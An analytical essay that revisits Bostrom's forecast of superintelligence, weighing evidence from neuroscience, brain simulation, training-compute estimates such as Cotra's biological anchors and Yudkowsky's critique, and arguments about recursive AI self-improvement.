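Work on deaf cats also suggests that some brain areas keep their function even when their input changes. These cats are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, the advantage disappeared. The area seems to have continued locating things, using sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the cats' vision.

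Bostrom's statement that young brains can often compensate for damage also needs qualifying. According to Makin and Krakauer, most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, since some children with damage to the left hemisphere come to process it normally in the right hemisphere. But the right hemisphere takes some part in language in healthy people, so this isn't an entirely new function for it.

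Other researchers think this goes too far. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that strengthening existing connections can explain everything. In people born blind, visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with complex grammar and to harder arithmetic problems, although language and arithmetic are very different from seeing. People with stronger responses to grammar also do better on grammatical tasks. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) also argues for reorganisation, based on the finding that blind readers use a wider set of brain regions than the usual reading area to identify Braille letters.

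But Xiao and colleagues also report evidence that some of the cortex's organization is inborn. In people born without eyes, the visual cortex still has much of the pattern of internal connections that normally forms a map of the visual field. The researchers suggest that long-range connections, which are partly under genetic control, limit what functions each area can develop.

This weakens Bostrom's argument but does not refute it. The cortex may use similar circuits and learning rules throughout, as he thought, but have long-range wiring that steers each area towards a particular job. Anyone copying the brain would then have to discover that wiring too, which would take more neuroscience than he allowed for.

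### How much structure fits in the genome

A simple calculation supports him against the idea of a complete inborn wiring plan. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, starts from the human genome's 3 × 10^9 letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, less than a gigabyte. He assumes 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. To name the target of one synapse among 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so a full list of connections needs

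10^11 × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. With Bostrom's 5,000 synapses per neuron, the gap grows to about three million. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring, which may be quite short. The rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, for instance, describes a grid of any size.

Yet Zador used the calculation to argue that learning is not the main source of animal abilities. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his view, animals learn so quickly because evolution has built an enormous amount of experience into the wiring rules. He concluded that AI researchers should look for similar rules. He and his colleagues later used artificial networks to study how a small genome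 could specify a much larger circuit, in Shuvaev, Lachi et al. (2024), *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

Bostrom inferred from the brain's limited hard-wiring that engineers would need only a limited amount of neuroscience. Zador's argument weakens this inference, because a short set of rules can still be very hard to find, as a short password can, and evolution had countless animals on which to test its rules.

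Zador suggested that training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and childhood learning, since the network usually starts with little built-in knowledge. If so, engineers who don't know the brain's wiring rules can make up for this with far more data than a child receives. Zador doubted that larger versions of existing methods would be enough, and wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since become far better at language than he expected, without copying the wiring of the cortex.

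### Simulating brains, from Blue Brain to the fruit fly

A more literal way to learn from the brain is to simulate one. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that the Blue Brain project aimed to finish simulating a column of cortex, with between 10^7 and 10^8 synapses, within two to three years. He wrote that success would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power that human intelligence needs.

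The project announced the end of its first phase in November 2007, within the expected two to three years, with a model of a rat's cortical column. Its main scientific account came in 2015, when Henry Markram, who led the project, and dozens of colleagues published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a cubic millimetre. They had measured only a small part of the wiring and used rules to fill in the rest. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it did not perform any task, so it could not provide the evidence Bostrom hoped for. An upper bound on the computing needed for intelligence requires a simulation that behaves intelligently. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

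Markram's larger plan was to simulate the human brain, which he said in 2009 was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter complaining that the project's aims were too narrow and its management poor. A mediator largely agreed with them, and the project replaced its leadership and turned towards shared research tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending roughly €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, software and experimental brain-like computers, but it did not simulate a human brain.

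Researchers have done better with small brains. In 2024 a large collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate most of these neurons, giving them all the same simple electrical behaviour. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding when a fly tastes sugar. This modestly supports Bostrom's assumption that simple standard units can replace real neurons.

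The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2025 another team published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Later that year, American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, but they had to build its wiring from general data about mice. By 2026 nobody had mapped the connections of a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one.

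The worm *C. elegans* shows that faster computers alone would not have made this approach work. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. A simulation needs 7,000 × 100 × 5 = 3.5 million ops by the method behind Bostrom's upper bound. A good personal computer of 1997 was already about 30 times as fast, yet researchers still cannot reproduce the worm's full behaviour from its wiring. The wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strong the connections are, how they change, or what chemical signals travel outside them.

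### The method that worked

The breakthrough came from backpropagation, the method Bostrom had thought unsuitable. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, far beyond the limit he had given of a few thousand neurons, and took less than a week to train. The Toronto group used units that were easier to train and switched off random units during training to keep the network from just memorising its examples, but the learning rule was still the one from 1986.

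Zador lists three reasons why networks improved so much while remaining similar to those of three decades earlier. Computers became several orders of magnitude faster, the internet made huge collections of labelled images possible, and networks with many layers learned which features to detect, so programmers no longer had to specify them.

Bostrom could have expected some of this, since he himself blamed AI's earlier failures on slow computers. Yet he took backpropagation's poor results on large networks as evidence against the method. Those results were also partly due to slow computers, along with a shortage of data and some technical problems that researchers later solved.

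His other objection held up for longer. The ImageNet network learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand, and nobody can label everything a general intelligence needs to know. Researchers got around this by having networks predict the next piece of their training data. When a network predicts the next word in a text, the text already contains the right answer.

A language model has a separate output for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and each output gives a probability. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "floor" 0.3, the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "mat" and +0.3 for "floor". Each of the other words has an error equal to its probability. Any written sentence is therefore enough to compute the signed errors for every output unit, which Bostrom thought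 would be very hard to get. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights so that "mat" becomes more likely in that context.

The same approach works for images. In 2016 DeepMind researchers trained networks to predict each pixel from the ones before it. Results for text improved greatly after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. This type of network calculates which other words matter most to each word, and it can process all the words of a training text at once. By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, mainly by having it predict the next word.

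Companies later added training with rewards for good answers or correct solutions. Bostrom had expected the brain's main learning rule to need a supplement of this kind, although this training also uses backpropagation to change the model. Language models did not need the sensors and robot limbs he described, because they learn from descriptions of the world by people who have senses.

### What this owed to neuroscience

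The units and weighted connections come from a simplified picture of the brain. Zador adds that convolutional networks, a later design that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, were based partly on the visual cortex. The network that won in 2012 was of this type. Zador also traces reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, partly to research on how animals learn.

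Most of this was available before Bostrom wrote. Kunihiko Fukushima described a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1980, and Yann LeCun was training one by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The fifteen years of new neuroscience that Bostrom was waiting for added little to the software that worked. Google's researchers developed the transformer to translate text and did not base it on new findings about the brain. In *Where are the cores in this thing?* (2022), Gardner described the powerful networks of recent decades as "effective but non-neuromorphic", meaning that their design does not follow the brain's. He also recalled that backpropagation had prompted neurobiologists to look for parallels in real brains, so ideas were also moving from machine learning to neuroscience.

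The 2012 guess was wrong as a forecast about neuroscience. Neuroscientists did not know the brain's learning rules or the structure of a newborn's cortex well enough by then to give programmers a design, and they still do not. In March 2008, Bostrom reported no major breakthrough in general AI.

2012 looks remarkably good as a date for a general way of learning from data, but Bostrom was lucky. The ImageNet result depended on an old algorithm, gaming hardware and a large set of photographs, and he had not based his date on any of them. He was right about the broader approach, since networks of simple units with a general learning rule did outperform hand-written knowledge, and engineers did not need to understand the brain first.

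## Adding the computing needed for learning

For the software, Bostrom proposed building a machine that knows little at first and learns as a child does. His hardware dates are for a machine fast enough to run a brain in real time, but a child needs decades to become a competent adult. He gave no figure for the computing this learning would take.

Bostrom knew that training took a lot of computing. One advantage he listed for AI was that a later system could load the connection strengths of an earlier one and skip the training. But someone still has to train the first system, and his timetable doesn't account for that.

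### The price of one upbringing

Bostrom's own numbers are enough to reconstruct the missing entry, although he never made this calculation himself. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so one human upbringing costs

10^14 ops × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations at his lower bound, and

10^17 ops × 10^9 seconds = 10^26 operations at his upper bound.

A computer just fast enough to run the brain would take thirty years. At the lower bound, a machine that started in 2004 would finish in 2034, a year after Bostrom's date for superintelligence. To finish in three months, the computer would have to be 120 times as fast. That would take 6.9 more doublings, or 6.9 to 10.4 years at his doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

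| Speed needed to run the brain | Bostrom's dates | Machine that can train it in three months | Training finished if started at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 | 2011 to 2018 | 2008 to 2014 |
| 10^17 ops | 2015 to 2024 | 2022 to 2034 | 2019 to 2030 |

The last column assumes that researchers start as soon as a computer can run the brain, then keep moving the half-trained system to the fastest machine available. They would get through thirty years of learning in about 4.5 years if computer speed doubles every 12 months, or 6 years if it doubles every 18 months. But they would need the world's fastest computer throughout, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years for a machine that fast. A ten-year delay would move the slowest case for a three-month run from 2034 to 2044.

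Hardware reached both higher speeds within the corrected ranges. IBM's Sequoia supercomputer passed 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 120 times the lower bound, in June 2012. Reaching 120 times the upper bound takes about 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 8-bit precision, and Nvidia had a cluster of 10,752 in November 2023. No supercomputer has reached that speed at 64-bit precision.

The reconstruction makes two assumptions that favor Bostrom's estimate. The first is that the machine could learn 120 times faster than a human, although he wanted it to learn partly by interacting with human adults. A machine running at that speed would wait twenty minutes of its own time for a reply that took ten seconds. It would have to learn mostly from recordings or simulations, or pool the experience of 120 slower robots. The second assumption is that the first attempt at raising the machine would succeed. Ten attempts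 in a row would take two and a half years, and ten at once would need 3.3 more doublings of computing power.

### Moravec's factory machines

Moravec came closer to estimating the computing needed for training in a paper he submitted in December 1997, the same month as Bostrom's version 1.1. He planned to train a robot's program once, on a factory computer that might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, and then copy it.

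A computer 1,000 times as fast as a brain can process thirty years of experience in 11 days. If the robot runs at 10^14 ops, the factory computer runs at 10^17 ops, which is also Bostrom's upper bound.

Moravec's forecast therefore needs less correction than Bostrom's. Moravec predicted when a robot "brain" would cost $1,000, and by then a factory could buy 1,000 times as much computing for about $1 million. Bostrom predicted when the first machine of any price would be able to run a brain, and at that point no machine 1,000 times faster would exist.

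### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that based its forecast mainly on training compute. AXRP's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), describes the report as a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. A model could meet this definition without outdoing the best humans in every field, as Bostrom's superintelligence would have to.

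Cotra first estimated how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists them:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
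| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | brain's speed, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computing by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

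She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the upbringing calculation with a margin added. Thirty-two years at 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough, comes to 10^24 FLOP, and Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. One reason for a high figure is that engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. Another is that a low figure would imply that the largest training runs of the time, such as the one for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, had a good chance of producing transformative AI, but none did.

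The neural-network anchors, which had 65% of the weight between them, assume that a machine learns much less efficiently than a child. Cotra started from a network that does about as much computing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from machine-learning theory and experiments. The training compute is then

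FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait months. To illustrate with round numbers, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 1,000 seconds per example and 10^13 examples give 10^32 FLOP. Even at one second per example, 10^13 examples would be over 300,000 years of experience. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

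For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The resulting figure of 10^41 looks like a safe upper limit, since evolution worked by blind search, but it covers only the animals' brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the animals also needed a world to live in, and that simulating one could take far more computing than she counted.

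### When somebody could afford it

Cotra combined the anchors with three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the training compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years or so, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

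After 2025, these add up to about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so it can double with twice as many chips or with a method that needs half as many.

The model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

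In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her method in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* to account for research that AI systems could do before they reach human level. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right but one growth rate badly wrong. Using a 2025 review by John Crox, he reports that effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computing, but they had assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%.

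A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times that. Effective compute would reach the anchor in 28 years, in 2048, if it grew 2.5 times a year, and in 11 years, in 2031, if it grew 10.7 times a year. This ignores Cotra's faster start and her limits on growth, but 2048 is close to her median.

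Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, which would put the same anchor at 2040. That seems to be a mistake, since he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in computing before any gain from algorithms. *Takeoff speeds update* compares 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model with about 12 times in Epoch AI's data, and the 2.5 matches Cotra's assumptions.

That update moves the date for full automation of the economy in Davidson's model to around 2030, partly because it assumes faster growth in effective compute. It also cuts the training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP, on the grounds that AI could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a requirement 10,000 times lower is reached 3.7 years sooner.

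### How better algorithms lower the requirement

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained later image-recognition networks only until each matched the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computing to do this, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but could not yet test designs on a transformative task. The adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains, and matching the 2012 network had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very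 little research into algorithmic progress trends", and a blogger called Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness early.

Any fixed figure for training compute therefore goes out of date quickly. Suppose a task needed 10^26 FLOP with 2020 methods. Five years later it would need about 2.5 × 10^25 at Cotra's pace, but only 4 × 10^23 if algorithms had tripled in efficiency every year. Bostrom allowed for better programs when he estimated the speed needed to run a mind. An estimate of training compute would also have needed such an allowance, probably a larger one.

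Using a single growth rate for algorithmic progress is also a simplification. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, does this too, and lists one limitation of the approach: an improvement may help more at one scale of computing than at another. For example, a method that doubles the efficiency of a small network may do little for a large one.

### Training runs larger than an upbringing

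AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so most of these figures are outside estimates. The figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from OpenAI, and those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI.

| System | Year | Training FLOP | Upbringings at 10^23 | Upbringings at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.003 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25 | 0.025 |
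| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 5 |

Larger training runs were possible by 2026. Colossus 2, the largest AI site in November of that year, could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at a third of its peak 8-bit speed. A run of that size would be close to Cotra's lifetime anchor, but it would need the whole site for all three months.

AlphaGo Zero passed the lower upbringing figure in 2017, within the corrected range of 2011 to 2018, but it could only play Go. GPT-3 also passed that figure and had a far wider range of abilities, but it was still well short of human level. Grok 4 was the first in the table to pass the upper figure, and it did not match people in every area either.

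One reason is that networks learn less from each example than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, or roughly 225 billion words. A person reading 3.5 words a second without a break would need 2,000 years to read them, and would read only 3.5 billion words in thirty years. GPT-3 was trained on about 65 times as many words, but used only about a twentieth as much computing on each as a brain running at 10^14 ops would. Multiplying the two factors gives the three upbringings in the table. A similar total can come from a lot of computing on a little text or the reverse, and there is no reason to expect the same abilities from both.

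Children and language models also learn from different kinds of input. A child sees, touches and moves things, asks questions and finds out at once what its actions do, while a language model in its main phase of training learns from text that people have written. The model picks up far more facts than any person knows, but gets much less practice in carrying out a plan and correcting it when something goes wrong.

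Evolution's contribution is the hardest part to estimate. The upbringing figure starts at birth, so it leaves out the computation evolution used to produce the newborn's brain. If most of what makes children fast learners is in their inherited wiring, as Zador argued, engineers have to find a substitute or make up for it with extra training. Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, corresponds to repeating almost none of evolution's work, and the evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, to repeating all of it. The range is so wide largely because nobody knows how much of that work engineers have to repeat.

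### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in an essay. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He argued that they also use computation too differently, so knowing when computers will match the operations of a brain, or of evolution, doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

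He broke the date down into three unknowns. The first is the computing power available, which can be plotted on a graph. The second is how much people know about building minds, which also grows, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The third is how much computing human-level AI needs at each level of knowledge, and biology provides only one example, produced by a process very unlike engineering. On this view, Moravec and Cotra had carefully estimated the one part that was easy to estimate. The same would apply to Bostrom, who admitted that his figure of fifteen years for neuroscience was a guess.

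Yudkowsky did not think the errors would cancel out. He argued that an estimate that assumes today's methods will usually be too high, because knowledge accumulates. He gave the example of a forecast from about 2006 that added up all the computing done by evolution and concluded that AI was very far off. The advances that followed came from training large networks by backpropagation, an older method that needs far less computing than evolving them. He expected more efficient methods to replace Cotra's brain-sized training runs in a similar way well before 2050.

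He also doubted that a halving every two or three years could describe progress in algorithms. If it did, researchers should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times the computing that AlphaGo used. He found this hard to believe, because some abilities depend on ideas that extra computing cannot replace. Cotra had separated such breakthroughs from steady improvement, but a smooth growth rate represents them poorly.

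Another complaint was that such forecasts tend to put AI about thirty years away, no matter when they are made. Cotra's date of 2050 was thirty years after her report, and Bostrom's date of 2033 was 36 years after his. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show an error in either calculation.

### Karnofsky's reply, and the evidence since

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would build transformative AI and how her compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. He used the anchors to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. On his blog, Cold Takes, he drew two conclusions that depend less on the details: AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within about a decade, and even some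 of the most extreme training requirements would probably become affordable this century.

This is a fairly good defence of the method. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and an approach that needs less computing would only make AI arrive sooner, which is compatible with an upper bound. The defence is weaker for the 2050 median. If the known errors mostly make the estimate too late, as Yudkowsky argued, the central date should be earlier than the calculated one. Yudkowsky also thought that a long and careful report would make its median seem authoritative, however many warnings came with it.

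Events since then have supported Yudkowsky on some points and Cotra on others. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and her own revision and the later reviews moved closer to his view. But he also expected faster progress to come from new ideas that would make her calculations irrelevant, and Alexander finds in Astral Codex Ten that this had not happened by early 2026. Companies mostly scaled up the kind of network that already existed in 2020. The main exception was letting models do more computing while they answer, a practice that spread from about 2024. It improved results noticeably, but Alexander considers it too small a change to explain a twenty-year error.

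The best evidence for Cotra's approach is that capability has risen regularly with computing. Researchers have found scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a network's errors will fall as its size, data and training compute increase. These held well enough for companies to plan training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. If ability could not be predicted from computing at all, as a strict reading of Yudkowsky's comparison with energy suggests, the formulas should have failed often.

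But scaling laws describe how performance changes with computing, and don't show where on the curve human-level AI lies. Cotra needed the anchors for that, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms after adjusting for algorithms tripling in efficiency each year for five years. That is past the lifetime anchor but about 1,000 times short of the lowest neural-network anchor, so it is consistent with nearly every view of which anchor is right.

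Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and the plausible ones are near the middle. Errors in the computing requirement also change the date less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold error moves the date by 7.5 years if effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, but by only three years if it grows 10.7 times. This helps only if the growth continues. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that it probably can until 2030, though shortages of chips or energy, or a loss of investor confidence, could slow it earlier.

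He also suggests that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, since AI systems can do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, while the tests he cites measure the length of the tasks it can finish once trained. Models trained mainly to predict the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, can do many long tasks. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, which Cotra took more seriously in 2022.

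Some forecasters have since continued to estimate the computing needed, but without basing the estimate on the brain. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute an automated programmer needs by measuring how long a coding task existing models can complete and extending the trend. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons because it starts from the performance of real AI systems. The forecasters still have to decide how long a task a model must complete before it can replace a programmer, which they can't determine from data about computing.

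## Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's dates for hardware and neuroscience lead only to human-level AI. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would follow soon after, and he gave four reasons:

- AI systems would help to build better AI systems, which would help to build better ones still.
- Faster chips would make an AI think faster even if nobody improved its software.
- Further improvements would be worth so much more at the human level that funding would rise.
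- Engineers could copy a skill from one machine to another.

Bostrom did not say how many years he meant by "soon", although the 2033 date depends on it. If human-level AI had arrived in 2012, the date he gave for the neuroscience, the gap between it and superintelligence could have lasted 21 years without missing the 2033 date. In his slowest case, with the arithmetic corrected, AI laboratories would not get fast enough machines until the end of 2031, which leaves two years for everything else.

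### Faster chips

Bostrom gave a number for only one of the four reasons, speed. If chips double in speed every 18 months, an AI that starts at human speed would be 32 times as fast after five doublings, or 7.5 years. It could then do a year of human thinking in about eleven days. To reach that speed by the end of 2033, it would have to start by the middle of 2026.

The result is only weak superintelligence. Bostrom assumed for this argument that the AI learned nothing new, so after 7.5 years it would produce ideas faster than at the start, but not better ones. A real system could use the time to study and might become expert in many fields. If some problems are beyond a human-like mind at any speed, it would still need better software to solve them.

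In the 2005 postscript, Bostrom added that a software copy of one person's brain would also be weakly superintelligent if it ran on a fast enough computer. People might then improve its design until it was qualitatively smarter, as well as faster, but this again depends on better software.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, discusses a bolder version of the speed argument, in which the AI systems also design the chips. He traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and to Yudkowsky. If doubling computing speed takes 18 months of research, researchers who think twice as fast finish the next doubling in nine months and the one after that in four and a half.

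| Speed compared with a human | Years if humans design the chips | Years if the AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 times | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 32 times | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The waits in the last column never add up to more than three years, so in theory the speed would become infinite within that time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but he thinks computers are so far from the physical limits that they could still change the world enormously before reaching them.

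The third column is a best case because it assumes that thinking is the only slow part of making a chip. Companies also have to build factories, install machines and test the chips, and a designer who thinks 32 times as fast still has to wait for all of that.

Both versions also assume that new chips make one mind faster. But chips now gain most of their power from extra processors, which can always run more minds but speed up a single mind only as far as its work can be divided. The largest AI site of 2026 has enough computing power for 29,000 brains even by Bostrom's upper estimate. If human-level software needed no more computing than that estimate, a company that obtained it today might have thousands of human-level workers without waiting for any doublings.

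### Copies and money

Bostrom expected AI systems' achievements to add up in a way that human achievements do not, because a new system can load what an earlier one has learned. He was less sure that engineers could combine the best parts of several systems into one, since that depends on how the systems are built.

Companies already routinely copy whole models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

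Copying the best model makes its ability more widely available without increasing it. Thousands of copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Moravec thought that research needs many "lottery tickets", and 30,000 copies would probably hold fewer distinct ones than 30,000 people.

Rising funding could help improve the most capable AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate financial feedback loop in which better AI earns more, and the earnings buy chips and data that improve AI further. The nine economists expect this loop to be slower than the one in which AI speeds up research directly.

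Bostrom expected funding to surge once AI reached human level, but much of the surge has come earlier, driven more by investors' hopes than by profits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The early money may have brought human-level AI closer, but it leaves less room for funding to grow afterwards. A company that already spends tens of billions of dollars a year cannot increase its budget a thousandfold, because the world economy is not large enough.

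### Why feedback can fade

Bostrom's most important reason is the first one, that AI improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good had made the same argument in 1965 and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But a feedback loop can also die out. Suppose the first generation of AI builds a second that is 50% better, the second builds a third that is 25% better still, and the percentage gain keeps halving. However many generations follow, AI never gets more than about 2.4 times as good as the first generation.

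Past research gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, because the easy discoveries come first. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress does not sustain itself when the number of researchers stays the same.

The usual reply is that the number of researchers would grow, because better AI amounts to more and better researchers, and that this may more than make up for the growing difficulty. Economic growth has accelerated before. Hutter cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Bostrom did not estimate how much a growing AI workforce would speed up progress or how much the growing difficulty would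 slow it, so we can't tell from his work which effect would be larger.

A small experiment supports the sceptics for now. Programmers have held a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that was already highly optimised, and they made only small contributions. But the test measured only how well the models could improve a nearly finished design, and a new kind of design might leave far more room for improvement.

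### Waiting for experiments and people

AI research also requires computing power, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs for released models. The other 90% went into experiments and other training. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can replace experiments have so far produced contradictory results.

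The same problem arises inside a program. Suppose a training run splits its computing equally between two processes. If AI eliminates nearly all the computing that one of them needs, the run still needs about half as much as before. After that quick gain, progress stops unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's language model, Claude, produces code so fast that the company's human reviewers have become the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the engineer's output.

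Bostrom could reasonably reply that a human-level AI could do the reviewing too, since by definition it has no weak area in which people are still needed. It could also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each. But it would still need to run experiments, and it could not finish a three-month training run in a day without far more chips. The objection is therefore stronger against a gap of weeks or months than against one of several years.

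### No single moment of "human level"

Bostrom wrote as if AI would reach the human level at some point and then pass it. Real systems are far above people in some areas and below them in others. This makes it hard to say when the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence starts. It also means that AI progress might speed up only in the areas where AI is already strong.

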